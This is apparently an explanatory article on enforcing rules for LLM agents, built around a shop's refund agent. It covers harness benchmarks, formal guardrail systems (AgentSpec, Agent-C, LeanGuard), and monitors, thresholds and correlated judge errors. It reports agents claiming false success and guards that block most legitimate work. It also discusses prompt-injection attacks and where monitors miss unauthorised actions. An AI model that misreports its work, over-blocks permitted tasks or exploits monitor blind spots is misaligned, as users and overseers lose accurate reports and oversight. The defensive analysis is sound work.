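All of this is OpenAI's own account of a product it sells. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but gives no comparison project or defect rate. In an earlier commentary on the post, Böckeler points out the company's interest in the result and says that the account lacks verification of how the software behaves. The second criticism goes slightly too far, since the agents test fixes in the running application, but Lopopolo doesn't report how often those tests catch a fault. He also says the team doesn't yet know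 whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

### Harness against model

We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much the harness contributed and how much the model did. Zhang and colleagues collected leaderboard results for the same model under different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart under SEAL. But the two harnesses differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these scores which differences mattered.

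Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three models and three harnesses. Each of the nine combinations attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with at most 50 steps per attempt. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context and did not retry failed tool calls or validate outputs. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools, retried some failures and returned clearer error messages. The full harness added a check at every step, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state.

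| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness produced an average variance of 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the 2.37 produced by changing the model. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance in these nine scores and the model for about 3%. Just under 10% comes from their interaction, meaning that some harnesses suit some models better. Judging by the run logs, the full harness gained mainly by catching failed edits, ineffective tests and incomplete fixes before submission. This supports checking tool results and finished work, but the experiment added several mechanisms together, so the gain can't be attributed to any single one.

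The ratio depends heavily on what the experiment compared. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal coding scores and included a harness without most of the usual controls. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a much wider range of models and found the opposite. It tested eight models, from small and cheap to leading ones, on 54 benchmarks. Each model used two working harnesses. The gap between the strongest and weakest model effects was 5.2 times the corresponding gap for harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness 12% and their interaction another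 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs.

These findings are compatible. The model will probably matter more than the harness when a team is choosing between a small model and a leading one, but if the options are similar leading models, the team may gain more by improving its harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has the evidence closest to the refund agent's case. It tested three models under four harnesses on τ-bench's retail tasks, and changing only the harness shifted one model's success rate by 27 percentage points. That difference amounts to four tasks, because each pairing of model and harness attempted only 15 tasks, once each.

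*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed how reliably 22 benchmarks rank what they test. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model-and-harness systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone. A shop should therefore test the combination it plans to deploy, since a model's rank under another harness may not carry over.

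### Whether better models will need less harness

Better models might manage their own context and recover from their own errors, which would make much of the harness unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that Claude Code's developers redesigned components instead of removing them. This is weak evidence, because the complexity of a harness doesn't measure how much each part still contributes. In one result they survey, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

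Switching off one component at a time gives more relevant evidence. Wang, Zhao and Ding did this with two models and a deliberately small context. Without summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of context in 67 of 72 browser-task attempts, and its score fell by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on those tasks by 0.18 but left Qwen's unchanged. Some components therefore compensate for weaknesses that only some models have, and a better model could make them unnecessary. None of these studies tests this directly by running successive generations of a model under the same two harnesses to see whether the gap in scores shrinks.

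The benchmark scores are also a poor guide to hard limits, because they measure how many tasks an agent completes, while a refund cap exists to prevent certain payments. A better model may propose fewer unapproved $260 refunds, but it still has no authority to approve its own exceptions.

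## Writing limits as rules and enforcing them at each tool call

Ordinary code can enforce the refund agent's three rules only if each rule is written as a test that gives a yes or a no for every call the model might propose. "Refund each order only once" is clear enough for a shop assistant, but to write the test, someone has to decide whether store credit counts as a refund and whether a refund counts if the payment service never confirmed it.

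The 200-dollar cap limits an argument of the call, the identity rule fixes an order of events, and the once-per-order rule limits a count.

| Rule | Test on a proposed refund | What the code must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The amount is at most 200 dollars, or an unused approval exists for this order and this amount | The call and the register of approvals |
| Identity | An identity check succeeded earlier in the conversation, and the person it identified owns the order | The conversation's history and the order database |
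| Once per order | No refund on this order has ever started | A permanent record of refunds |

These tests are stricter than the sentences they replace. An approval names one order and one amount, so the agent can't use it for a different refund. The identity test also checks that the customer owns the order, because otherwise a customer who proved her own identity could collect a refund on a stranger's purchase. The shop also has to apply the tests to every tool that gives money back, since a cap on card refunds wouldn't stop the agent from issuing a 260-dollar gift card through another tool.

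### A forbidden call in the code

The enforcement code can be short:

```
check_refund(order, amount):
  if the amount is not a positive number,
     or any needed record is missing:        deny
  if verified_customer != owner(order):      deny, "verify the customer"
  if amount > 200 and there is no unused
     approval for (order, amount):           deny, "ask a supervisor"
  if refunds_started(order) > 0:             deny, "a refund has already started"
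  mark the refund as started and any approval as used
  allow
```

Suppose a verified customer returns a 120-dollar kettle. The model proposes the refund, every test passes, the code marks the refund as started, and the harness calls the payment service. The call times out, so the model proposes the same refund again. The harness intercepts this second call before it reaches the payment service. The records are readable, the customer owns the order, and the amount is below 200 dollars. But the order already has a started refund, so the code denies the call and returns the reason to the model.

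If the code counted only confirmed refunds, it would count zero and allow the call, and the customer might receive 240 dollars. The code also has to do the count and the marking as a single step, or it could count zero refunds for both of two calls that arrive together.

Under the strict count, a customer whose first payment really failed gets nothing until someone finds out what happened. The code can stop the shop from paying twice but can't make sure that the customer gets paid.

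### What a watching monitor can enforce

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that the same imbalance holds for monitors that observe each step of a program just before it happens and can halt the program, but have no information about its later steps or what it would have done in other circumstances. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if each run can be judged on its own, later steps cannot undo a violation, and every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

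Computer scientists call a policy with these features a safety property, which roughly requires that nothing bad ever happens. "No order gets two refunds" is a safety property because any run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, when the second refund goes out, and the monitor can halt the agent just before that. "Every valid claim eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record breaks it, because the payment might still come at the next step. The monitor therefore never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would prevent the payment.

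A safety rule may need very little memory. One of Schneider's examples bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message. The identity rule forbids refunds until a check succeeds, so it also needs only two states. The once-per-order rule needs more memory, because the monitor must keep a separate two-state record for every order the shop has ever taken.

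Rules about leaking information are harder to enforce, because checking them requires comparing runs. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether an email address has an account with the shop. The reply "I can't find that order" may give this away, depending on what the agent would have replied about another address, but the monitor has access to only one run. The shop can instead enforce a stricter rule that the monitor can check within one run, such as requiring the same fixed reply after every failed identity check.

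A stricter rule always works in this sense, because forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. Schneider points out the extreme case, a policy that forbids every run and so enforces all the others. His theory also shows that several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together, so the shop can write and test its three rules separately.

Besides halting the agent, a harness can insert or suppress actions. Later theorists proved that monitors with these added powers can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. For instance, if the agent ends a conversation without settling a valid claim, the harness could add the claim to a supervisor's queue. Settling the claim would then depend on the harness and the supervisor, not on the model.

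### Events the harness can't prevent

A promise to answer every valid claim becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. If the deadline is 48 hours, a record of a valid claim left unanswered for 49 hours already shows a violation. But Schneider's monitors can't enforce every safety property, and they can't enforce this one because the deadline still passes if they halt the agent. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, which allowed them to reason about timing rules.

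The control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built supervisory control on a similar distinction in the 1980s. In their theory, a supervisor watches the sequence of events that a system produces. The supervisor can disable controllable events but not uncontrollable ones. The refund agent's harness can disable a tool call, but not a customer's message, a timeout or a payment that the payment service has already begun.

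The theory gives an exact test for whether a supervisor can enforce a rule. Let L be all the histories the system can produce and K the histories the rule allows, where every beginning of an allowed history is also allowed. The supervisor can keep the system within K, without forbidding anything K allows, only if the following holds:

if s is in K, u is uncontrollable, and s followed by u is in L, then s followed by u is in K.

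In other words, an event that the supervisor can't stop must never lead out of the allowed set. For example, suppose the rule is that the service may pay each order at most once, but the service sometimes completes a request after reporting a timeout. The rule allows the history "request, timeout, request" because it contains no double payment. But the service may now pay both requests, and the harness can't stop either payment, so the rule fails the test. To enforce the rule, the harness has to disable the second request before any double payment has happened, which is why the code above counts refunds that have started.

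Ramadge and Wonham showed that when a rule fails the test, there is always a largest part of it that a supervisor can enforce, though that part may be empty. Better information can enlarge the enforceable part. For example, if the payment service can confirm that a request has permanently failed, the harness can safely allow a retry after that confirmation. The shop then pays at most once, and fewer customers have to wait.

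### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

Several research teams have built languages in which developers can write such rules for LLM agents. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present one in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. The shop's cap might look like this:

```
rule @cap_refund
trigger Refund
check amount_over_200
      !supervisor_approved
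enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to call the refund tool, AgentSpec checks the two conditions, which are Python functions. If both are true, it pauses and asks a person. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model examine its own plan and propose something else. AgentSpec attaches to LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result and at the end of the task. An action that matches no rule goes ahead.

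The team tested it in three settings. The first was a code-writing agent given 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. The researchers wrote 25 rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the test measures how well rules catch known dangers. In total, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%. The total rises to 91% without two types of risk for which the rules flagged nothing because, on inspection, the agent's code didn't contain the fault it had been told to write. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with a side-channel weakness. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

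Without rules, a household robot agent completed between 0% and 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 hazards by checking, before the robot poured a liquid, whether the target was on a list of things that may get wet. In eight driving scenarios where a self-driving system had broken a traffic law or become stuck, rules taken from earlier work prevented the failure every time.

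The checks are fast. Reading in a rule took 1.4 milliseconds on average, and evaluating its conditions took 1.1 to 2.8 milliseconds, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds. These times don't include waiting for a person to inspect an action or for a model to examine itself.

Writing rules by hand takes work, so the team also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the robot, these rules caught only 71% of the hazards, though about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. One rule banned all pouring, even to water plants. Another was meant to limit speed in fog and rain but applied only to the fast lane.

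### Agent-C: rules applied while the model writes

AgentSpec checks a tool call after the model has finished proposing it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still generating the call. Its language has operators such as Before, After and Forall. The shop's identity rule would use Before to require that, before any refund on an order, the agent has called the identity tool and the tool has returned the order's owner.

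As the model writes a call, Agent-C reads the tool's name and then its arguments. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts the rules mention, adds the call to the history, and translates the history and rules into a logical formula. It passes the formula to a solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. The solver checks whether some continuation of this history could still satisfy every rule. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C erases the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read on its next turn.

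Erasing part of a call requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Providers of closed models don't expose all of these, so for such models Agent-C discards the whole answer and prompts again. Kamath and colleagues compared both methods on the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks with partial erasing and 36.5% with re-prompting. It generated 359 tokens per turn with partial erasing, of which Agent-C rejected 18, and 600 with re-prompting, of which Agent-C rejected 257.

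Schneider's limit applies to "after" rules, which require one action to follow another. For example, a rule might require an agent to close every file it opens. The agent could always close an open file later, so the solver never finds a violation during the run. Agent-C detects the open file only when the model tries to finish, and then ends the run in an error state because it can't make the model close the file. The proof that whole runs obey the rules therefore covers only runs that end normally.

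The main test used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with three trials each. A task counts towards "utility" only if the agent completes it without breaking the policy.

| Retail tasks | Runs that obeyed the policy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guardrail | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guardrail | 93.0% | 76.5% |
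| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

In 17 more retail scenarios, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29% of them when unguarded and in none with Agent-C.

Agent-C's perfect scores against its formal rules follow from its design, because it blocks any call that breaks them. The gains in utility are more informative, though some may come from tasks that the unguarded agent completed while breaking a rule. The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec's language. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%.

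Agent-C slows the agent more than AgentSpec does. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail. An AgentSpec check takes only milliseconds, so most of AgentSpec's extra 76 seconds probably comes from what the agent does after a refusal.

### LeanGuard: a proved decision and an explanation

A well-written rule can still fail if the program that applies it has a bug. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean 4, a programming language in which developers can also write mathematical proofs about a program and have the computer check them.

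A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rule. A permit places a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules a call out. The decision is

allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no error occurred).

A call that no permit covers therefore fails by default, whereas AgentSpec allows calls by default. The last condition matters for rules that depend on something not having happened. If the record of past refunds is missing, a program that treats it as empty would allow a new refund. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and denies the call.

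Rules can refer to the past through three operators: PREVIOUS (true at the last relevant event), ONCE (true at some earlier event) and SINCE (true without a break from some earlier event until now). A developer can restrict each operator to one customer, one conversation or one resource. The once-per-order rule needs ONCE, restricted to the order, so that a refund in last week's conversation still counts. A rule using SINCE could require that nobody has changed the account's email address since the identity check. LeanGuard records an admitted call before running the tool, as the refund code above does, so a timeout doesn't let the agent repeat the call.

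Sankar and colleagues gave this language an independent definition in temporal logic, a formal system for statements about events in time. They proved that, for every possible history, LeanGuard's code gives the verdict the definition requires. The computer checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so the proofs don't delay tool calls.

The LeanGuard tests used 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that a blocked call had not run, and once with a guard that also named the rule the call broke and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

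| All five models | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Without a guard, at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard none did, again by design. The explanations clearly changed the agents' behavior. Agents repeated fewer blocked calls and later properly carried out 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5% with bare denials (p = 0.02). The effect on task completion is much less certain. The rise from 68.9% with bare denials to 70.9% with explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and so could the remaining gap to the unguarded agents (p = 0.21). The drop in completion from no guard to bare denials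 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007).

The retail result is a warning for the refund agent. Even with explanations, the guarded retail agents, which are its closest counterparts, completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks than unguarded ones. Some of this drop may come from a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which the researchers made stricter than the benchmark's policy and which contributed to 158 refusals. They report no timings for the live check.

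LeanGuard can also look for a permitted version of a denied call without asking the model. In a replay of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it found one for 88 of them, taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. In 64 of those 88, it changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so the effect on task success is unknown.

Someone also has to define which changes preserve what the customer wanted. Lowering the $260 headphone refund to $200 would satisfy the cap but leave the customer $60 short, and the once-per-order rule would then stop the agent from refunding the rest.

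### What the guarantees assume

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If no rule covers a call | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| What the team proved | Nothing; the evidence is from tests | Every accepted call leaves a history that can still satisfy the rules | The code's verdict matches the formal meaning of the rules for every history |
| Reported cost in time | Milliseconds per check | 44% more time per task than with no guardrail | Not reported for live checks |

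Both proofs take the formal rules as given, so neither can detect a rule that someone wrote down wrongly. In one of Agent-C's published examples, the retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account, but the formal version accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks whose card it is, a refund could go to a stranger's gift card. A language model drafted LeanGuard's policies and the researchers corrected them by hand, but they leave out some of the benchmark's requirements, such as when the agent may transfer a customer to a person.

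The enforcement code also needs accurate information about the database and what the customer has approved. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database during a run. They record a customer's consent through a tool they gave the agent. If the model can call this tool without asking the customer, the proof guarantees only that the model reported consent. LeanGuard doesn't let the agent write approval records, and it ties each confirmation to one exact action. But in the LeanGuard experiments, a separate model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes, including an approval that ignored the customer's payment limit.

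Finally, every action that matters has to pass through the check. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace this requirement to 1972, along with a second one, that nobody can tamper with the check. A refund agent that could also run arbitrary commands on the shop's server might reach the payment service directly or edit the refund code. LeanGuard refuses commands whose effects it can't determine, but it doesn't govern what an agent writes to a customer. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues looked separately at customer-service and travel attacks that did harm only through the agent's reply, such as a false statement of policy. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

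### How many responses does a guardrail need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator with few responses can reduce the variety of outcomes. The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The table below meets this assumption, because no letter appears twice in a column.

| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B |
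|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | s |
| 2 | q | t |
| 3 | r | u |
| 4 | s | p |
| 5 | t | q |
| 6 | u | r |

A regulator that always uses A gets six different outcomes. If it sees each disturbance first and uses A for disturbances 1 to 3 and B for 4 to 6, it gets only p, q and r. It can't do better in any table of this kind, because with six disturbances and two responses, at least one response must be used for three or more disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

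This bound doesn't apply to a hard limit, because a hard limit breaks the bound's assumption. If the harness refuses every refund, the shop pays nothing whether the request comes from an honest customer, an impostor or a confused model. One response is enough for all of them, so the law doesn't show that a guardrail needs as many responses as there are attacks, at least when the only outcome that matters is whether a forbidden payment happens.

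The assumption is more realistic when the outcome is whether each customer gets the right treatment, since a refusal that is right for an impostor is wrong for an honest customer. LeanGuard's results on DTap show how much legitimate work a blunt rule can block. The agents could read records but had no authority to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no legitimate tasks at all. The overall figure exaggerates the loss somewhat, because in the medical tasks the guard blocked even patient registration. Without those tasks, legitimate success fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. The rule did little harm in telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes. Legitimate success there stayed at about 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

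The denials on τ²-bench show which situations a larger set of responses would have to cover. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 of them by what the agent should have done instead. In 534 cases it needed a different tool, in 298 an earlier step such as an identity check, in 252 different arguments and in 185 the customer's approval. In 191 the action was already done, and in 153 the policy didn't allow it at all. With a bare denial, the agent gets the same answer in all six situations, but with an explanation it learns which rule failed. Ashby's law doesn't predict how much that helps, because it covers only the number of available responses, not whether the agent will use them well.

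## Building monitors and setting their thresholds

The refund agent's three rules are exact, but the shop also has policies that ordinary code can't check. Refunds should go to customers whose goods were really faulty, and replies should promise only what the shop will do. For these, the shop needs a monitor that estimates how likely a violation is, and a threshold above which the harness treats the estimate as an alarm.

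### Tests, trained classifiers and model judges

| | What it observes | How developers build it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The state of the environment, such as the refund record | They write down the expected result | Misses faults nobody thought to check for |
| Trained classifier | Text, tool names or other features of a run | They fit it to examples labelled safe or unsafe | Fails on tools and wording absent from its training data |
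| Model judge | Whatever the prompt includes | They write instructions for a language model | Misreads context, often in the same cases as other models |

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares classifiers with model judges at detecting false success, in which an agent reports completing a task that the environment shows it failed. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the τ²-bench domains where only the agent can act. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers that weigh the words in a run found four to eight times as many false successes as the best model judge. The paper recommends checking directly against the environment when more is at stake, as in the final check of the refund agent's reply against the order database.

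Trained classifiers do much worse in unfamiliar settings. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on synthetic agent runs from AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. Both include prompt injection attacks, in which text is planted in tool results to redirect the agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless run, so 0.5 is chance. All five detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

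One of them, a word-based classifier, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift itself, apparently because it had learned how the data were generated. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but under 5% of attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, a model judge with no training on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo, though Meta had already evaluated its prompt on that benchmark. A new shop with no labelled conversations should therefore start with a judge. A classifier is a good option once the shop has enough examples of its own.

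Judges have particular trouble determining whether a user has authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

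### What a monitor can observe

In situation s, a monitor receives the input h(s). Its verdict depends only on h(s), so if h(s₁) = h(s₂), it can't distinguish s₁ from s₂, even with a better model or a different threshold.

Suppose the refund agent tells two customers that their money is on its way, but one of the payments failed. A judge that reads only the messages can't tell which one. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports that a judge reading only the request and the reply couldn't detect faults that the same model detected when told to check each step.

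More input can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its judge's input so the agent can't argue the judge into approving an action. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. In its tests, adding both back made the judge worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions users had plainly requested. Even with the chosen input, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

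The best addition is a trustworthy fact that distinguishes the two situations. For example, the same command can send code to a private project or a public one, so Anthropic later gave its judge information about the destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that such additions were the main reason the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research. The refund monitor should likewise receive the order record, not just the agent's account of it.

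### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and 100 of them break policy. A monitor catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 calls that comply.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks policy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The monitor classifies about 98% of calls correctly, yet only 90 of its 288 alarms, or 31%, are right. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general relationship in terms of odds:

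odds that an alarm is right = (catch rate / false-alarm rate) × odds of a violation

Here the odds that an alarm is right are 45 × 1/99, or 5 right alarms for every 11 wrong ones. If only 10 calls a day broke policy, about 4% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

This problem is often easy to miss in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. That figure rose to 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary ones and fell to 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks. A model judge in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alarms were right on a test set where 8.1%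 of runs were rogue. If only 1% of runs were rogue, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 15% of its alarms would be right.

Serious violations may be rarer still. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. This count leaves out any violations the monitor missed.

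The shop won't know its violation rate in advance, but it can estimate it from the alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points to a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

violation rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With 288 alarms in 10,000 calls, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct 1%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the same 288 alarms would imply a violation rate of about 1.6%.

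### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a call breaks policy, c_stop the cost of stopping a harmless call and c_miss the cost of letting a violation through. Stopping the call has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_stop, and allowing it has an expected cost of p·c_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

p > c_stop / (c_stop + c_miss)

Suppose a needless stop costs 5 dollars of a supervisor's time and a missed violation costs 95 dollars. The threshold is then 5%, so the harness should stop every flagged call, even though 69% of them are harmless. The monitor's errors cost 198 × 5 + 10 × 95 = 1,940 dollars a day, compared with 9,500 dollars without a monitor. But if a needless stop costs 50 dollars because customers leave, the threshold rises to 34%, and only 31% of flagged calls are violations. Acting on the alarms would then cost 10,850 dollars a day, more than the 9,500 dollars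 without a monitor, so the shop should ignore them.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. It also needs a separate c_miss for each kind of call, because a mistaken 180-dollar gift card costs more than a mistaken 15-dollar one. If c_miss equals the card's value and c_stop is 5 dollars, the threshold is 2.7% for the 180-dollar card and 25% for the 15-dollar card.

A monitor's score is often not the probability the formula needs. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate on training data in which half the examples are violations. On that data, a score of 0.8 means the odds of a violation are 4 to 1. In the shop, where there is one violation for every 99 harmless calls, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of 3.9%. The score has to be about 0.84 to reach the 5% threshold.

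This correction works only if violations and harmless calls look the way they did in training. Abbasi and colleagues set one detector's threshold to catch 80% of training attacks, then tested the detector in domains where every tool was new. Its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%. The shop should recheck its threshold on labelled cases whenever it gives the agent new tools.

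Anthropic's judge works in two stages, the first more cautious than the second. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the case before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At the shop's 1% violation rate, the second stage would prevent about 802 needless stops a day and let through about 10 more violations. That is worthwhile unless a missed violation is more than about 77 times as bad as a needless stop. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Miss rates also depend on the kind of case. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's second-hand summary of a stress test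 with deliberately ambiguous permissions, gives a miss rate of 81%.

The shop also has to decide whether an alarm stops one call or the whole conversation. At a 2% false-alarm rate per call, a harmless conversation with 20 calls has a 33% chance of at least one alarm if the errors are independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect with a probe, a classifier that reads the agent model's internal activations. With a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if the flags were independent, but they clustered in the same episodes. If an alarm stops the whole conversation, the shop therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per conversation.

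### When a second monitor helps

The shop could add a second monitor with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate. The benefit depends on how often both monitors make the same mistake and on whether one alarm is enough to stop a call.

| Per 10,000 calls | Independent errors | Second monitor repeats 80% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either flags: violations missed | 1 | 8 |
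| Stop if either flags: false alarms | 392 | 238 |
| Stop only if both flag: violations missed | 19 | 12 |
| Stop only if both flag: false alarms | 4 | 158 |

Requiring both monitors to agree would raise the share of correct alarms from 31% to 95% if their errors were independent, but only to 36% if their errors overlapped by 80%.

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from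 the same provider. A judge from the same provider as the refund agent's model may therefore approve mistaken refunds that it would have proposed itself.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated LLM judges' errors were when they chose the better of two responses. Ten small open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so their average vote had the same variance as that of about 3.5 independent judges. This equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

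If two monitors each miss a fraction m of violations, the fraction both miss is m² + ρ·m(1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the shop's monitors, m is 0.1, so both would miss about 3 of the 100 daily violations at a correlation of 0.21, and about 6 at a correlation of 0.56. These figures are illustrative, because choosing between responses is a different task from monitoring tool calls.

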